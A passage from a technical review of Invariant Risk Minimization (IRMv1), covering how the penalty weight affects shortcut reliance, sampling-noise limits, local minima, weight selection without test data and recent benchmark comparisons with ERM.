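| Label-generated | News | 41.7% | 79.8% | −4.1 |
| Label-generated | Films | 14.7% | 72.8% | −2.2 |
| Confounding | Book reviews | 50.1% | 63.8% | −3.6 |
| Confounding | News | 24.4% | 69.9% | −11.7 |
| Confounding | Films | 62.2% | 69.1% | −2.2 |
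| Selection bias | Book reviews | 54.4% | 72.1% | −5.5 |
| Selection bias | News | 75.6% | 83.6% | −4.5 |
| Selection bias | Films | 20.9% | 70.1% | −7.8 |

IRMv1 is more accurate in all nine comparisons on reversed data, by 6.9 to 58.1 points, but less accurate on familiar data, by 2.2 to 11.7 points. Some loss on familiar data is unavoidable because the shortcut helps as long as it holds. It is hard to tell how much of the shortcut's influence IRMv1 removed, since the comparison includes no model trained without the shortcut. On book reviews with inserted words, IRMv1's accuracy fell from 75.8% on familiar data to 67.2% on reversed data, so some reliance on the shortcut probably remained.

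Grunenwald and colleagues also narrowed the gap between the environments. With no gap, IRMv1 behaved like ERM. They report that even a very slight gap began to help and that accuracy tended to rise as the gap widened. They give no numerical threshold, so the 0.05 from Colored MNIST is still the most definite figure.

Label noise separated the methods further. As the share of flipped labels rose from 0 to 25%, ERM's accuracy with label-generated shortcuts dropped from 80.7% to 30.9% on news and from 41.2% to 6.1% on book reviews. IRMv1's rose from 73.3% to 80.5% on news and stayed at about 67% on book reviews. Noise makes the text a worse guide to the label while the inserted word remains just as reliable, so ERM relies more on the word. ERM was ahead by seven points on news without noise, where it could predict the label well without the shortcut, much as the defence would predict.

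The evidence on confounding is less secure. Grunenwald and colleagues write that IRMv1 consistently beat ERM at all four weights they tried, from 50 to 125. But in their figures for that search, ERM beats IRMv1 on confounding at every weight, on all three tasks and at all four noise levels. On news with 20% noise, ERM scores 81.4% and IRMv1 at most 78.3%, whereas the main results put ERM at 24.4%. The search averages over several shortcut strengths, but that alone doesn't seem enough to explain the gap between the two ERM scores.

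### One architecture, several weights

Changing the weight λ between 50 and 125 mostly changed accuracy by a few points. One exception was news with selection bias and 20% noise, where raising λ from 100 to 125 cut accuracy from 79.7% to 61.2%. Grunenwald and colleagues chose 100 because it did best or nearly best on reversed data in most settings, so this choice also relied on the kind of data that IRM is supposed to do without.

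They also tested a more natural shortcut, the association between gender and profession in 397,000 short biographies, using a penalty weight of 1,000. They formed ten pairs of professions, such as physician and nurse, and sampled the biographies so that gender matched the profession's usual pattern in 99% of one environment and 80% of the other. They also flipped a quarter of the training labels. When the pattern was reversed, average accuracy was 43.4% with ERM and 78.8% with IRMv1. IRMv1's gain over ERM was 43.9 points for professions with similar biographies and 26.9 points for those with dissimilar ones, because ERM relied less on gender when the professions were easy to tell apart.

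In a third test, Grunenwald and colleagues put "Morgan Freeman" into positive film reviews and "Adam Sandler" into negative ones, replacing an existing name in 5% of the reviews. The pairing held always in one training environment and 85% of the time in the other. The researchers measured reliance on the shortcut as the drop in accuracy when a review receives the misleading name, averaged over positive and negative reviews. The accuracy column covers unaltered reviews and reviews with matching and misleading names.

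| λ | Accuracy | Average drop | Drop, negative reviews | Drop, positive reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ERM) | 0.739 | 0.186 | 0.221 | 0.151 |
| 10 | 0.745 | 0.146 | 0.179 | 0.114 |
| 25 | 0.740 | 0.120 | 0.160 | 0.080 |
| 50 | 0.732 | 0.082 | 0.134 | 0.031 |
| 75 | 0.726 | 0.061 | 0.124 | −0.001 |
| 100 | 0.704 | 0.049 | 0.148 | −0.051 |

Raising λ from 10 to 100 reduces the average drop from 0.146 to 0.049 and accuracy from 0.745 to 0.704. The last two columns show that at 100, the misleading name makes positive reviews easier to classify, and the drop for negative reviews is larger than it was at 75. Grunenwald and colleagues point out that these two effects partly cancel in the average. If one ignores the signs, the average effect of the name is about 0.06 at a weight of 75 and 0.10 at 100. The increase from 75 to 100 therefore makes the model more sensitive to the name while also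 lowering its accuracy.

The best weight also depends on how common the shortcut is. When 10% of the reviews contained a planted name, accuracy was highest at a weight of 10. When 25% did, weights of 25 and 50 tied for the highest accuracy, and Grunenwald and colleagues considered 50 the best compromise. Across all their experiments, which used the same frozen encoder and a single linear layer, they favoured weights from 10 to 1,000. The weight needed careful tuning even though these environments were informative, so the defence can explain why IRMv1 fails in uninformative environments but not why it is sensitive to the weight.

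### The non-linear objection remains

Grunenwald and colleagues trained only a linear layer so that any difference between ERM and IRMv1 would come from the objective. Their results therefore do not answer the non-linear objection. A linear layer on 768 features cannot behave one way near the training data and another way elsewhere, as the ball construction of Rosenfeld and colleagues requires. It also has far too few parameters to memorise roughly 70,000 or more noisy training labels. Most of their tests have two environments and one planted shortcut, which is roughly the setting where the linear theory allows IRM to succeed. They acknowledge that large trainable networks may satisfy the penalty without the intended benefit, and name full training of language models as the next step.

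Dranker and colleagues had already taken that step with BERT and found much smaller gains. The two sets of results are not directly comparable, because BERT's training labels had no added noise and the text predicted them better than the marker did. Separating the two explanations would require changing only how much of the network is trainable while keeping the task and environments fixed, and no experiment here does that.

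A more philosophical defence came in December 2026 from Lopez-Paz, who argues in *Against All Likelihood* that a statement's truth is shown by its stability when circumstances change, rather than by its probability. A model of the true process may therefore have a higher training error than one that uses shortcuts, as in Colored MNIST. Critics of IRMv1 can accept this argument for seeking invariance, because they dispute whether the penalty finds it. In one of the paper's examples, a network that has learned to add three-digit binary numbers may fail on four-digit ones because, in Lopez-Paz's words, "nothing in the learning objective constrains behavior outside the training domain". Rosenfeld and colleagues make the same complaint about IRM.

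## What does raising the weight do to the solution?

In the film-review experiment of Grunenwald and colleagues, raising the weight λ from 75 to 100 made the model less accurate and more sensitive to the planted name. This would be unexpected if raising λ simply traded training accuracy for invariance. IRMv1 is ERM at λ = 0 and approaches scalar IRM as λ grows without limit, but the solutions in between need not improve steadily.

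Only two quantities are sure to move in one direction. Let f₁ minimise the training loss plus λ₁ times the penalty, and let f₂ do the same for a larger weight λ₂. Neither can beat the other at the other's own weight, and adding the two inequalities gives

(λ₂ − λ₁) · (penalty of f₂ − penalty of f₁) ≤ 0.

If the objective is minimised exactly, raising the weight never increases the penalty and therefore never lowers the training loss. The model's reliance on the shortcut and its loss in a new environment can each rise or fall.

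### Opposite paths in the two-bit example

The table shows how the best odd predictor in the two-bit example changes as the weight rises, with half the squared error as the loss and unlimited data. The first case is the earlier one where scalar IRM fails, which has a digit error of 10%. The second uses the error rates of the original Colored MNIST, including a digit error of 25%. As before, the test loss is for reversed colours.

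| λ | Colour coefficient (digit error 10%) | Test loss (digit error 10%) | Colour coefficient (digit error 25%) | Test loss (digit error 25%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.246 | 0.30 | 0.598 | 0.98 |
| 100 | 0.248 | 0.31 | 0.350 | 0.65 |
| 1,000 | 0.275 | 0.33 | 0.098 | 0.44 |
| 10,000 | 0.323 | 0.37 | 0.011 | 0.38 |
| ∞ | 0.331 | 0.38 | 0 | 0.38 |

A weight of 1,000 removes about five sixths of the colour coefficient when the digit error is 25%, but increases it by 12% when the digit error is 10%. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* plots the failing case and shows the same smooth rise. Kamath and colleagues had to find these solutions by listing every point where the objective's gradient is zero, because ordinary optimisers sometimes stopped at the wrong one.

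The two cases also respond at different weights. With a digit error of 10%, the summed penalty at the ERM solution is 0.0000035, so a weight of 100 hardly changes the solution. With a digit error of 25%, the penalty is 0.0036, about a thousand times larger. In the failing case, a cautious weight therefore does little harm. But someone who raises the weight until the penalty has a visible effect ends up with a worse predictor than ERM.

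### Sampling noise sets an upper limit

With unlimited data, the correct predictor has a penalty of exactly zero, so no weight is too large for it. This changes with a finite sample. Suppose the predictors multiply the digit bit by a number c, and the true digit error is 25% in both environments, but the samples happen to give 24.5% in one and 25.5% in the other.

At c = 0.5, the correct value, the losses are 0.37 and 0.38, and the derivatives in the penalty are −0.005 and +0.005. The summed loss is 0.75 and the summed penalty is 0.00005. At c = 0, which predicts nothing, the summed loss is 1 and the penalty is 0. Predicting nothing therefore has the lower total once λ exceeds about 0.25/0.00005, or 5,000. (The exact optimum is then close to 1/λ, which is practically zero.)

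The solution jumps because the objective has two local minima, and which one is lower changes as the weight rises. Values of c between 0 and 0.5 don't offer a compromise. At c = 0.25, the summed penalty is 0.0078, more than 150 times its value at 0.5.

The limit is proportional to the sample size, because sampling error shrinks with the square root of the sample size and the penalty squares that error. A difference of one percentage point between two measured error rates is typical of samples with about 3,750 examples each. With 25,000 examples per environment, the limit would typically be about 33,000, which is below the effective weight of 100,000 in the original sample code.

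The same arithmetic explains why the penalty is useful. A predictor that uses only the colour, with errors of 10% and 20%, has a summed loss of 0.51 and a summed penalty of 0.0098 at c = 0.7, so its limit is about 50. A good weight lies above the limit for the shortcut and below the limit for the invariant feature, and collecting more data raises only the invariant feature's limit. The transition is more gradual when a predictor can combine both features, and judging by the table, this example needs a weight of 1,000 or more.

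Kamath and colleagues study a version with three environments and both bits. The true digit error is 25% everywhere, and the colour errors are 10%, 20% and 30%. To imitate sampling, they change the digit errors to 24.5%, 25.5% and 25.1% and the colour errors to 10.5%, 19.5% and 30.2%. At small weights, IRMv1 gives similar solutions for the exact and the altered numbers. As the weight increases, the solution for the altered numbers suddenly drops to the zero predictor, which is also the scalar IRM solution for those numbers. The drop occurs at a weight of roughly 9,000, according to a first-order calculation.

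This result depends on the third environment. With only the first two altered environments, an odd predictor has two coefficients and two equations, which it can satisfy exactly with 0.40 on the digit and −0.08 on the colour. Noise then makes scalar IRM use colour in reverse, but doesn't make the predictor collapse. The third environment adds another equation, and two coefficients are too few to satisfy all three. A large network has far more freedom and can usually satisfy all the sampled equations, so it may avoid this collapse.

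Kamath and colleagues conclude that the weight should grow with the sample. If the data stay fixed and λ goes to infinity, IRMv1 probably approaches scalar IRM on the noisy sample and finds no good invariant predictor. If λ stays fixed and the data grow, it approaches IRMv1 on the true distribution. Letting both grow "at an appropriate rate" may lead to scalar IRM on the true distribution, but they do not give a rate. In the one-coefficient example, λ would have to grow more slowly than the sample size, because the limit on λ is proportional to the sample size.

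Even that would only reach scalar IRM, which is the wrong target when the digit error is 10%. Full IRM is no easier to apply to samples, because noise in every measured correlation probably means that no predictor is exactly invariant. Kamath and colleagues suggest allowing the shared classifier to be slightly worse than the best one in each environment, but leave open how to implement this.

### Where training starts

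The valleys also matter without sampling noise. When the digit error is exactly 25% in both environments, the slope of the IRMv1 objective at c is

(1 − 2c) · (λ·c·(1 − 4c) − 1).

The product c(1 − 4c) is at most 1/16, so if λ is below 16, the slope is negative from c = 0 to the correct value of 0.5, and gradient descent from zero reaches that value. If λ is above 16, a second minimum appears near zero. At λ = 1,000, this minimum is at c = 0.001, and gradient descent with small steps ends there from any start below about 0.249. The total is 0.9995 at that minimum and 0.75 at the correct predictor.

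In the noisy example, a run that starts on the other side, near 0.5, keeps the useful predictor even when λ is far above 5,000, because a local minimum remains there at every weight. Whether a large weight ruins a model therefore depends on where the parameters were when the weight took effect, which is one reason practitioners schedule the weight.

Arjovsky and colleagues described the general pattern for linear models in 2019. With squared loss, the ellipses of the three-variable example become ellipsoids in the space of coefficients, all passing through zero. The solutions with zero penalty lie where the ellipsoids intersect. This intersection has several separate pieces, one of which contains the zero predictor. They noted that the objective is therefore non-convex and sensitive to initialisation. As λ grows, the ridges between the pieces grow too, while the differences in training loss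 that should guide the choice between them stay the same.

Networks usually start with small outputs, on the zero predictor's side of the ridge. They can move in many more directions than a single coefficient can, so the threshold of 16 does not apply to them. But it shows that an optimiser can fail at weights hundreds of times smaller than the limit set by sampling noise. The same failure may explain why Huh and Baidya's penalty method drove networks to output zero for every image.

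### The scale of the labels and outputs

In regression, the effect of a given λ depends on the units of the data. Multiplying the labels and predictions by k, for instance by changing metres to centimetres, multiplies both the squared loss and the derivative in the penalty by k². The penalty squares that derivative, so it grows by a factor of k⁴. Changing the units therefore has the same effect as multiplying λ by k². In the three-variable example, the correct predictor beat the ERM solution once λ exceeded about 41. If every variable were recorded in units a tenth as large, that threshold would be about 0.41.

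Xiao and Madhyastha (2021), in *A call for better unit testing for invariant risk minimisation*, report a related sensitivity to the scale of the true coefficients. They tested four settings of the larger version of the three-variable problem, with and without a hidden common cause and with two kinds of noise. They drew the true coefficients from a Gaussian with a scale of either 0.35 or 0.1. IRMv1 beat ERM in all four settings at 0.35 and lost in all four at 0.1. ERM trained without trouble at both scales.

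Their explanation is that IRMv1 does badly when the true coefficients are far from 1, the value of the fixed classifier. The derivation gives no reason to expect this, because the feature map can take any size and only its product with the classifier matters. The k² rule doesn't explain the result either, since a weaker effective penalty would bring IRMv1 closer to ERM, not make it worse. Local minima are a more plausible cause, and Xiao and Madhyastha mention that IRM tends to fall into them when λ is badly tuned.

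The experiment is hard to interpret further because changing the coefficients while keeping the noise the same also changes how informative each feature is, and the report gives no value for λ. It also states that at the larger scale a coefficient has a 70% chance of lying between 0.5 and 1.5, which is impossible for a Gaussian centred on zero. Still, the result is a reason for caution about the early tests, because Arjovsky and colleagues' success was easy to reproduce at one scale and disappeared at another.

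In classification, the labels have no units, but the size of the outputs still matters because, as Wald and colleagues note, larger margins weaken the penalty on separable data.

### Shrinking a shortcut without removing it

Even in the successful case, a finite weight leaves the model with some reliance on the shortcut. The colour coefficient in the table is 0.098 at a weight λ of 1,000 and 0.011 at 10,000, or roughly 105/λ. Wang, He and Cui (2026), in *From Objectives to What Models Learn*, trace this behaviour to the form of the penalty near zero. They apply Landau theory, a method from the physics of phase transitions that uses the first few terms of an energy function to predict how a quantity such as magnetisation appears or vanishes. They treat the training objective as the energy and the model's reliance on a feature as the magnetisation.

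Their simplest model has one feature X and predicts βX, where β is the product of two trainable numbers, u and v, as in a two-layer network. Weight decay adds (μ/2)(u² + v²) to the loss. In environment e, let cₑ be the average of XY and qₑ the average of X². The derivative in the IRMv1 penalty is then qₑβ² − cₑβ, and the average squared derivative is

mean(cₑ²)·β² − 2·mean(cₑqₑ)·β³ + mean(qₑ²)·β⁴.

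Since β = uv, these terms are of fourth, sixth and eighth order in u and v. The penalty has no second-order term, so it does not affect the curvature of the objective at u = v = 0, and this curvature determines whether the model starts to use the feature.

A comparison of costs shows why this matters. For a given β, the cheapest factors are equal in size, so weight decay costs μ|β|. An absolute value has a corner at zero, and a cost of this kind can hold β at exactly zero when the feature's signal is weak. A quadratic penalty on u steepens the corner. A penalty on β² is flat at zero and cannot do that. Statisticians will recognise the difference between the lasso, which sets coefficients to zero, and ridge regression, which only shrinks them. Wang and colleagues derive the exact solution when both kinds of penalty are present:

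|β| = max(0, |a| − √(μ(μ + λ₂γ))) / (m + λ₄γ).

Here a is the average of XY over all environments, m is the curvature of the loss, γ measures how much the feature varies between environments, and λ₂ and λ₄ are the weights of the quadratic and quartic penalties. With a = 0.5, m = 2.25, γ = 1 and μ = 0.2, values from one of their experiments, the result is:

| Weight | β with the quadratic penalty only | β with the quartic penalty only |
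|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.133 | 0.133 |
| 0.5 | 0.056 | 0.109 |
| 1.05 | 0 | 0.091 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.003 |

Methods that make the average features equal across environments use a penalty with a quadratic term and can eliminate a shortcut at a finite weight. The IRMv1 penalty starts at fourth order. V-REx, which penalises the variance of the loss between environments, also has a penalty that starts at fourth order under certain conditions.

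*Invariant Risk Minimization Is A Total Variation Model* (2024) gives a counterexample with the same pattern, for a variant of IRM that averages over a range of classifiers instead of fixing one. The objective is 1 − (2/5)Φ + λΦ², where Φ is a single number, and its minimum is at Φ = 1/(5λ) for any weight λ above 1/5. The worst-case loss is lowest at Φ = 0, which no fixed weight reaches. The paper proposes a weight that depends on the feature map.

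### What Wang and colleagues predict and observe for IRMv1

Wang and colleagues classify IRMv1 as having a leading fourth-order term, a negative sixth-order term and a positive eighth-order term. They predict that reliance on a feature approaches zero slowly as the weight rises, but that it may not fall steadily and may drop sharply at large weights.

The pair of valleys again explains this. In a single environment the penalty is β²(c − qβ)², which is zero both at β = 0 and at β = c/q, the best predictor for that environment. If a shortcut's best coefficients differ only a little between environments, the penalty near them is small, and the optimum stays there until λ is large enough for the weighted penalty to outweigh the training loss the shortcut saves. For the colour-only predictor, the optimal coefficient falls from about 0.69 to about 0.014 when λ is near 50, then shrinks in proportion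 to 1/λ.

Wang and colleagues ran synthetic experiments with one stable feature, one shortcut and four noise features in four environments. As predicted, IRMv1's path was non-monotonic. Across the methods, the stable feature was weakened at lower penalty weights with 256 examples per environment than with 8,192, which fits the sampling-noise argument. Small ReLU networks behaved in broadly the same way, but the penalty weights at which changes occurred and the behaviour at large penalty weights depended on the network. Wang and colleagues also measured how many gradient steps the model needs to recover from a small disturbance. For IRMv1, this number peaks at intermediate penalty weights, where the negative sixth-order term flattens the objective, so training there can be slow as well as sensitive.

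They then tested images of MNIST digits with a bright corner patch that matched the label 85% of the time on average in training and 15% at test. They also flipped a quarter of the labels. They measured AUC, the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

In one version, all four training environments contained the same images with the same flipped labels and differed only in their patches. Matching the average features reduced the patch's influence to 1% of its value under ERM and raised the test AUC from 0.215 to 0.734, while the AUC for recognising the true digit class stayed at 0.98. V-REx did about as well at its best weights, but IRMv1 lost digit information earlier.

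This may result from how the penalty was estimated and applied rather than from its shape. As Wang and colleagues describe it, their IRMv1 squares a derivative estimated from a batch of 128 images per environment, without the two independent estimates that Arjovsky and colleagues use to avoid bias. For a well-calibrated predictor based on the digit, batch noise adds about 0.0018 to the average squared derivative. Such a predictor lowers the loss by about 0.13 compared with predicting nothing, so at weights above roughly 74 the noise adds more to the objective than the predictor takes off the loss, even though the predictor's true penalty is zero. Wang and colleagues also applied the full weight from the first step, when a network's outputs are small.

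In the other version, each environment had its own images, matched for similarity, and all the leading methods did worse. At a weight of 1,000, V-REx cut the patch's influence to 9% of its ERM value and kept a digit AUC of 0.96, but its test AUC was only 0.545. A small remainder of a shortcut can still change the ranking of examples if the score differences due to the digit have also shrunk. So whether a penalty removes a shortcut or only shrinks it can matter in practice. For IRMv1, Wang and colleagues ended the curve at the first weight where the digit AUC averaged 0.55 or less.

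The theory is exact only for one feature, squared loss and penalties written explicitly as quadratic or quartic terms. For IRMv1 and other established methods, the classification holds only while the model's reliance on the feature is small. The extension to networks assumes smooth activations, or a ReLU network that stays within one linear region. It describes where training settles, but not which features the network learns along the way. The theory does not yet provide a way to choose λ for a given network.

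A quadratic term is not always an advantage. A method that matches average features penalises any feature whose average differs between environments, even if its relation to the label never changes. In Wang and colleagues' synthetic data, the stable feature has the same average in every environment by construction, which favours the methods that eliminate shortcuts at a finite weight.

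## Can the weight be chosen without test data?

Practitioners usually set a training parameter by trying several values and keeping the one that does best on validation data held back from training, but this works badly for the IRMv1 weight λ. If the validation data come from the training environments, the shortcut predicts their labels as well as the training labels, so the comparison favours models that use the shortcut.

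The inequality in the previous section makes this precise: if training minimises the objective exactly, raising λ never lowers the training loss. With plenty of data, the validation loss is nearly the same as the training loss, so the lowest validation loss belongs to λ = 0, which is ERM. The two-bit version of Colored MNIST, with a digit error of 25%, shows how much this costs:

| λ | Validation loss | Validation accuracy | Test loss | Test accuracy |
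|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.22 | 85% | 0.98 | 10% |
| 100 | 0.25 | 75% | 0.65 | 75% |
| 1,000 | 0.33 | 75% | 0.44 | 75% |
| 10,000 | 0.37 | 75% | 0.38 | 75% |

The two loss columns rank the weights in opposite orders. Validation accuracy is no better as a guide. When λ reaches about 40, the predictor switches from following the colour to following the digit, which lowers validation accuracy from 85% to 75% and raises test accuracy from 10% to 75%. Someone selecting by validation accuracy would see no difference between the weights below 40 and would reject every weight that works.

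When the digit error is 10%, the penalty makes the predictor worse, so λ = 0 is the best choice, and the same procedure selects it. But the procedure also selects λ = 0 when the penalty would help, so it cannot be used to distinguish the two cases.

### How Arjovsky and colleagues picked the 2019 settings

In their linear experiments, Arjovsky and colleagues chose λ using one of three training environments. Colored MNIST has only two, and the penalty must be computed on both to show that colour is unreliable. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* documents that Arjovsky and colleagues instead drew IRMv1 settings at random and kept the network with the highest minimum accuracy over the two training environments and the test environment. They set ERM's parameters arbitrarily.

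Ranking networks by this score, their accuracy in their worst environment, selects those that ignore colour, which is the desired result. In its worst environment, a network that follows colour is right 10% of the time, one that guesses is right 50% of the time, and one that follows the digit is right 75% of the time. The effective weight of 100,000 in the original sample code is not evidence that such a value could have been found from the training environments.

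Kamath and colleagues removed this advantage by drawing settings for both methods from the 2019 distribution and comparing all the resulting networks, 100 per method, rather than the best ones. With squared loss, IRMv1 still had a much lower test loss than ERM on the original Colored MNIST. Selection on test data therefore doesn't explain IRMv1's lead over ERM, although it probably inflated the published 66.9%.

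They also marked the run with the lowest training objective, using a fixed λ of a million to compare the IRMv1 runs. That run's predictor had a notably higher test loss than one that always outputs zero, even though the selection score included the penalty. Memorisation may be the reason, since a network that fits every training label has both a low loss and a vanishing penalty. Selecting this way is also circular, because a score that includes the penalty needs its own weight. Kamath and colleagues wrote in 2021 that there was "no known principled approach for choosing λ".

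### DomainBed and its selection rules

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020), written by two of the four people who proposed IRM, argues that a method is incomplete until it includes a procedure for choosing its settings. In the paper's view, choosing settings is a learning problem at least as hard as fitting the model, and it needs its own assumption about how the test data relate to the training data.

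Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built a benchmark, DomainBed, with seven image datasets and nine methods, including ERM and IRM. Two of the datasets are artificial. These are Colored MNIST and Rotated MNIST, and the environments in Rotated MNIST contain digits turned by different angles. The other five (PACS, VLCS, Office-Home, Terra Incognita and DomainNet) contain natural differences, such as those between photographs and sketches. Each environment is used in turn for testing, while the others are used for training. For every method and test environment, they tried 20 random settings, and they repeated the entire study three times with new settings, initial weights and data splits, training 45,900 networks in total.

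They compared three ways of choosing among the 20 settings:

- **Training-domain validation** pools held-back examples from all the training environments and keeps the most accurate model. It assumes that test data resemble training data.
- **Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation** trains once without each training environment, scores each model on the environment it has not seen, and averages the scores. It then retrains on all the training environments with the best settings. It assumes that training and test environments come from a common distribution of environments.
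- **Test-domain validation** scores models on data from the test environment. Each method gets only 20 such scores, one per setting, for the network at the end of a fixed number of steps. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call this an oracle and do not consider it a valid way to benchmark.

Cross-validation that leaves out one environment at a time cannot choose the weight λ on Colored MNIST, even though it imitates the shift that IRM is meant to handle. Colored MNIST has two training environments, so holding one out leaves a single environment to train on. The ERM solution for that environment has zero penalty. With unlimited data and exact minimisation, it is therefore the best solution at every λ, and the cross-validation scores are the same for every weight.

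The scores can even be higher for worse settings. Suppose the training environments have colour errors of 20% and 90%, and the test environment has 10%. A network trained on only one of the training environments learns the link between colour and label that held there, so it is right only 10% or 20% of the time on the other. A network that has learned nothing scores 50%, so the rule selects settings under which training fails.

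Averaging over test environments also hides much of the difference between ERM and an invariant network on Colored MNIST. If the reversed environment is one of the two used for training, colour is nearly useless in the pooled data, and ERM relies on the digit. An ideal ERM network would therefore be right 75%, 75% and 10% of the time in the three test environments, for an average of 53%, while an ideal invariant network would average 75%. The 65-point difference in the reversed environment shrinks to 22 points when averaged over the three, and would add only about 3 points to an average over seven datasets.

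The study's main result was that ERM outperformed the best published results on four datasets. For PACS, VLCS and Office-Home, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained a ResNet-50 with standard image augmentation. For Rotated MNIST, they used a smaller convolutional network and no augmentation. Most earlier work on PACS and VLCS had used networks smaller than ResNet-50.

| Dataset | Best earlier result | ERM in DomainBed |
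|---|---|---|
| Rotated MNIST | 97.2% | 98.0% |
| PACS | 84.5% | 85.7% |
| VLCS | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Office-Home | 65.5% | 67.5% |

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that carefully tuned ERM matches the state of the art on all their datasets. This is weaker evidence against IRM than it may seem because, as they note, the environment in every dataset except Colored MNIST changes what the images look like but probably not how the images relate to labels. According to the theory of Ahuja and colleagues, IRM has no advantage over ERM under such a shift, whatever the weight.

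The selection rule matters most on Colored MNIST. In Khezeli and colleagues' results on the reversed environment, choosing the settings with test data raised IRMv1's accuracy by more than 50 points but barely changed ERM's.

### Penalty schedules and the size of the search

Users of IRMv1 must choose when to raise the weight as well as how large to make it. A large penalty can trap an untrained network near the zero predictor, so practitioners start with a small weight and raise it after some number of steps.

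By default, DomainBed sets the weight to 100 after 500 steps. Its random search draws the weight from 0.1 to 100,000 and the number of steps from 1 to 10,000, both evenly on a logarithmic scale, so half of the draws for each fall below 100. The effective weight in the 2019 sample code is at the upper end of the search's range for the weight.

Twenty draws cover this space thinly. If a dataset needs a weight within a particular tenfold range and a starting step within a particular tenfold range, a single draw has a 1 in 24 chance of meeting both conditions, and a search with 20 draws misses the region 43% of the time. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz repeated the search three times, which reveals the variation caused by random draws but doesn't remove it.

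For Colored MNIST, though, the main obstacle is probably how the weight is selected, not the number of draws. In the two-bit version, any weight above about 40 makes the predictor follow the digit, and 57% of the draws exceed 40, so a search would almost always include several such weights. The practitioner would then discard them based on validation data from the training environments.

If the initial phase is too short, the network has learned little besides colour when the weight rises. If it is too long, the network may already have memorised its training data, and the penalty then has no effect. *Rich Feature Construction* (Zhang, Lopez-Paz and Bottou, 2022) addresses this dependence on the length of ordinary pretraining by building a broad set of features first, so that penalised training can select among features that already exist. This deals with the starting point but does not provide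 a way to choose the weight.

### Benchmarks from 2026

Recent papers still use IRM as a baseline, and their results disagree sharply. Behnam and Wang (2026) proposed a rival method in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* and chose its penalty weight by accuracy on the test domain. In *eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)*, Medina, Miñoza and Ibañez (2026) drew 20 random settings from DomainBed's ranges. They decided when to stop training by the mean of average accuracy and worst-group accuracy, which is accuracy on the worst combination of label and shortcut. In *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026) studied text from several sources. They tried 16 random settings per method and dataset and selected among them by worst-group accuracy on validation data.

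| Study | Test | Measure | ERM | IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behnam and Wang | Colored MNIST | Accuracy | 27.2% | 21.3% |
| Behnam and Wang | PACS | Accuracy | 62.2% | 62.2% |
| Behnam and Wang | VLCS | Accuracy | 74.3% | 74.5% |
| Behnam and Wang | Office-Home | Accuracy | 56.5% | 56.1% |
| Medina and colleagues | Colored MNIST | Worst group | 25.1% | 64.6% |
| Medina and colleagues | Waterbirds | Worst group | 23.7% | 84.4% |
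| Medina and colleagues | CelebA | Worst group | 39.6% | 82.0% |
| Medina and colleagues | Spawrious, easy | Worst group | 84.1% | 86.2% |
| Medina and colleagues | Spawrious, hard | Worst group | 54.9% | 35.2% |
| Tan and colleagues | Three text datasets | Worst group | 57% | 59% |

On Colored MNIST, IRM is 40 points ahead of ERM in one study and 6 points behind in Behnam and Wang's. The 6-point deficit could easily be chance, since the standard deviation over their five runs is 11 points for ERM and 13 for IRM. They attribute IRM's low score to its enforcing the wrong kind of invariance for this dataset. That explanation is hard to accept, because the digit predicts the label equally well in every environment and so satisfies IRM's condition.

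A more likely cause is that the weight was too small. Behnam and Wang searched over weights of 0.5, 1, 2 and 5. If they used the same range for IRM, every value was below the 40 or so at which the two-bit predictor switches to the digit, and IRM would have behaved almost the same as ERM. Their training sets were also small, at 5,000 images per environment.

Some of the large gains that Medina and colleagues report for IRM may come from sampling, because ERM drew its training examples at random while IRM drew equally from each environment. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits where gender is a shortcut for hair colour, IRM also lost about four points of average accuracy. On the hard version of Spawrious, which contains generated pictures of dog breeds against changing backgrounds, IRM clearly failed, scoring 20 points below ERM, and the comparison does not isolate the reason.

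Tan and colleagues' task suits IRM badly for a reason unrelated to the weight. Each environment is a text source. About 20% of the texts from one source and 80% from the other have the positive label, and these shares reverse at test time. In training, a text with the same content is therefore more likely to be positive if it comes from the second source. Even a feature that describes only the content then fails IRM's condition, which requires the average label at each feature value to be the same in every environment. A gain of two points over ERM is therefore about what one might expect.

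### Choosing the weight with labels for the shortcut

Worst-group accuracy, the selection score that Medina and colleagues used, may help to choose the weight without test data. If the colour of each image is recorded, the score can be computed on validation data from the training environments by measuring accuracy separately for each combination of label and colour and taking the lowest. A network that follows colour is wrong on every image whose colour contradicts the label, so its worst-group accuracy is 0%. A network that follows the digit scores 75% in every group. In the two-bit example, selecting by worst-group accuracy therefore rules out every weight below about 40, without any data from the reversed environment.

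Worst-group accuracy is a useful guide only if the groups are defined by the label as well as the shortcut. In Tan and colleagues' experiments, worst-group accuracy on familiar data did not predict worst-group accuracy after the reversal. Their groups were presumably the sources alone, because if they had combined label and source, changing the mix of groups should hardly have affected the accuracy within each one. A classifier that recognises the source and outputs its more common label is right 80% of the time in both sources, so selecting by accuracy on the worse source still rewards the shortcut.

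This solution requires knowing what the shortcut is, which IRM was meant to make unnecessary. Once the shortcut is labeled, simpler methods can use those labels directly. Tan and colleagues resampled their training data so that the source no longer predicted the label, and then trained as usual. Worst-group accuracy averaged 64% when they repeated examples from the rarer combinations of source and label, and 65% when they discarded examples from the common ones, compared with 59% for IRM.

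Medina and colleagues also tested GroupDRO, which concentrates training on the group with the highest loss. Its worst-group accuracy was within about two points of IRM's on Colored MNIST, Waterbirds and CelebA, and 19 points higher on the hard version of Spawrious. IRM may still be worth using if labelling the shortcut is expensive, since it needs those labels only for the validation set, which is much smaller than the training set.

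### The conflict between loss and penalty

Another approach is to stop using the weighted sum as the objective. *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization*, mentioned earlier for adding a second constraint to the two-bit example, starts from the conflict between the gradients of the loss and the penalty.

The conflict is easy to see in the two-bit version of Colored MNIST. At λ = 100, the solution has a coefficient of 0.50 on the digit and 0.35 on the colour. The gradients there, averaged over the two training environments, are:

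| | Digit coefficient | Colour coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Slope of the loss | 0.1225 | −0.175 |
| Slope of the penalty | −0.001225 | 0.00175 |

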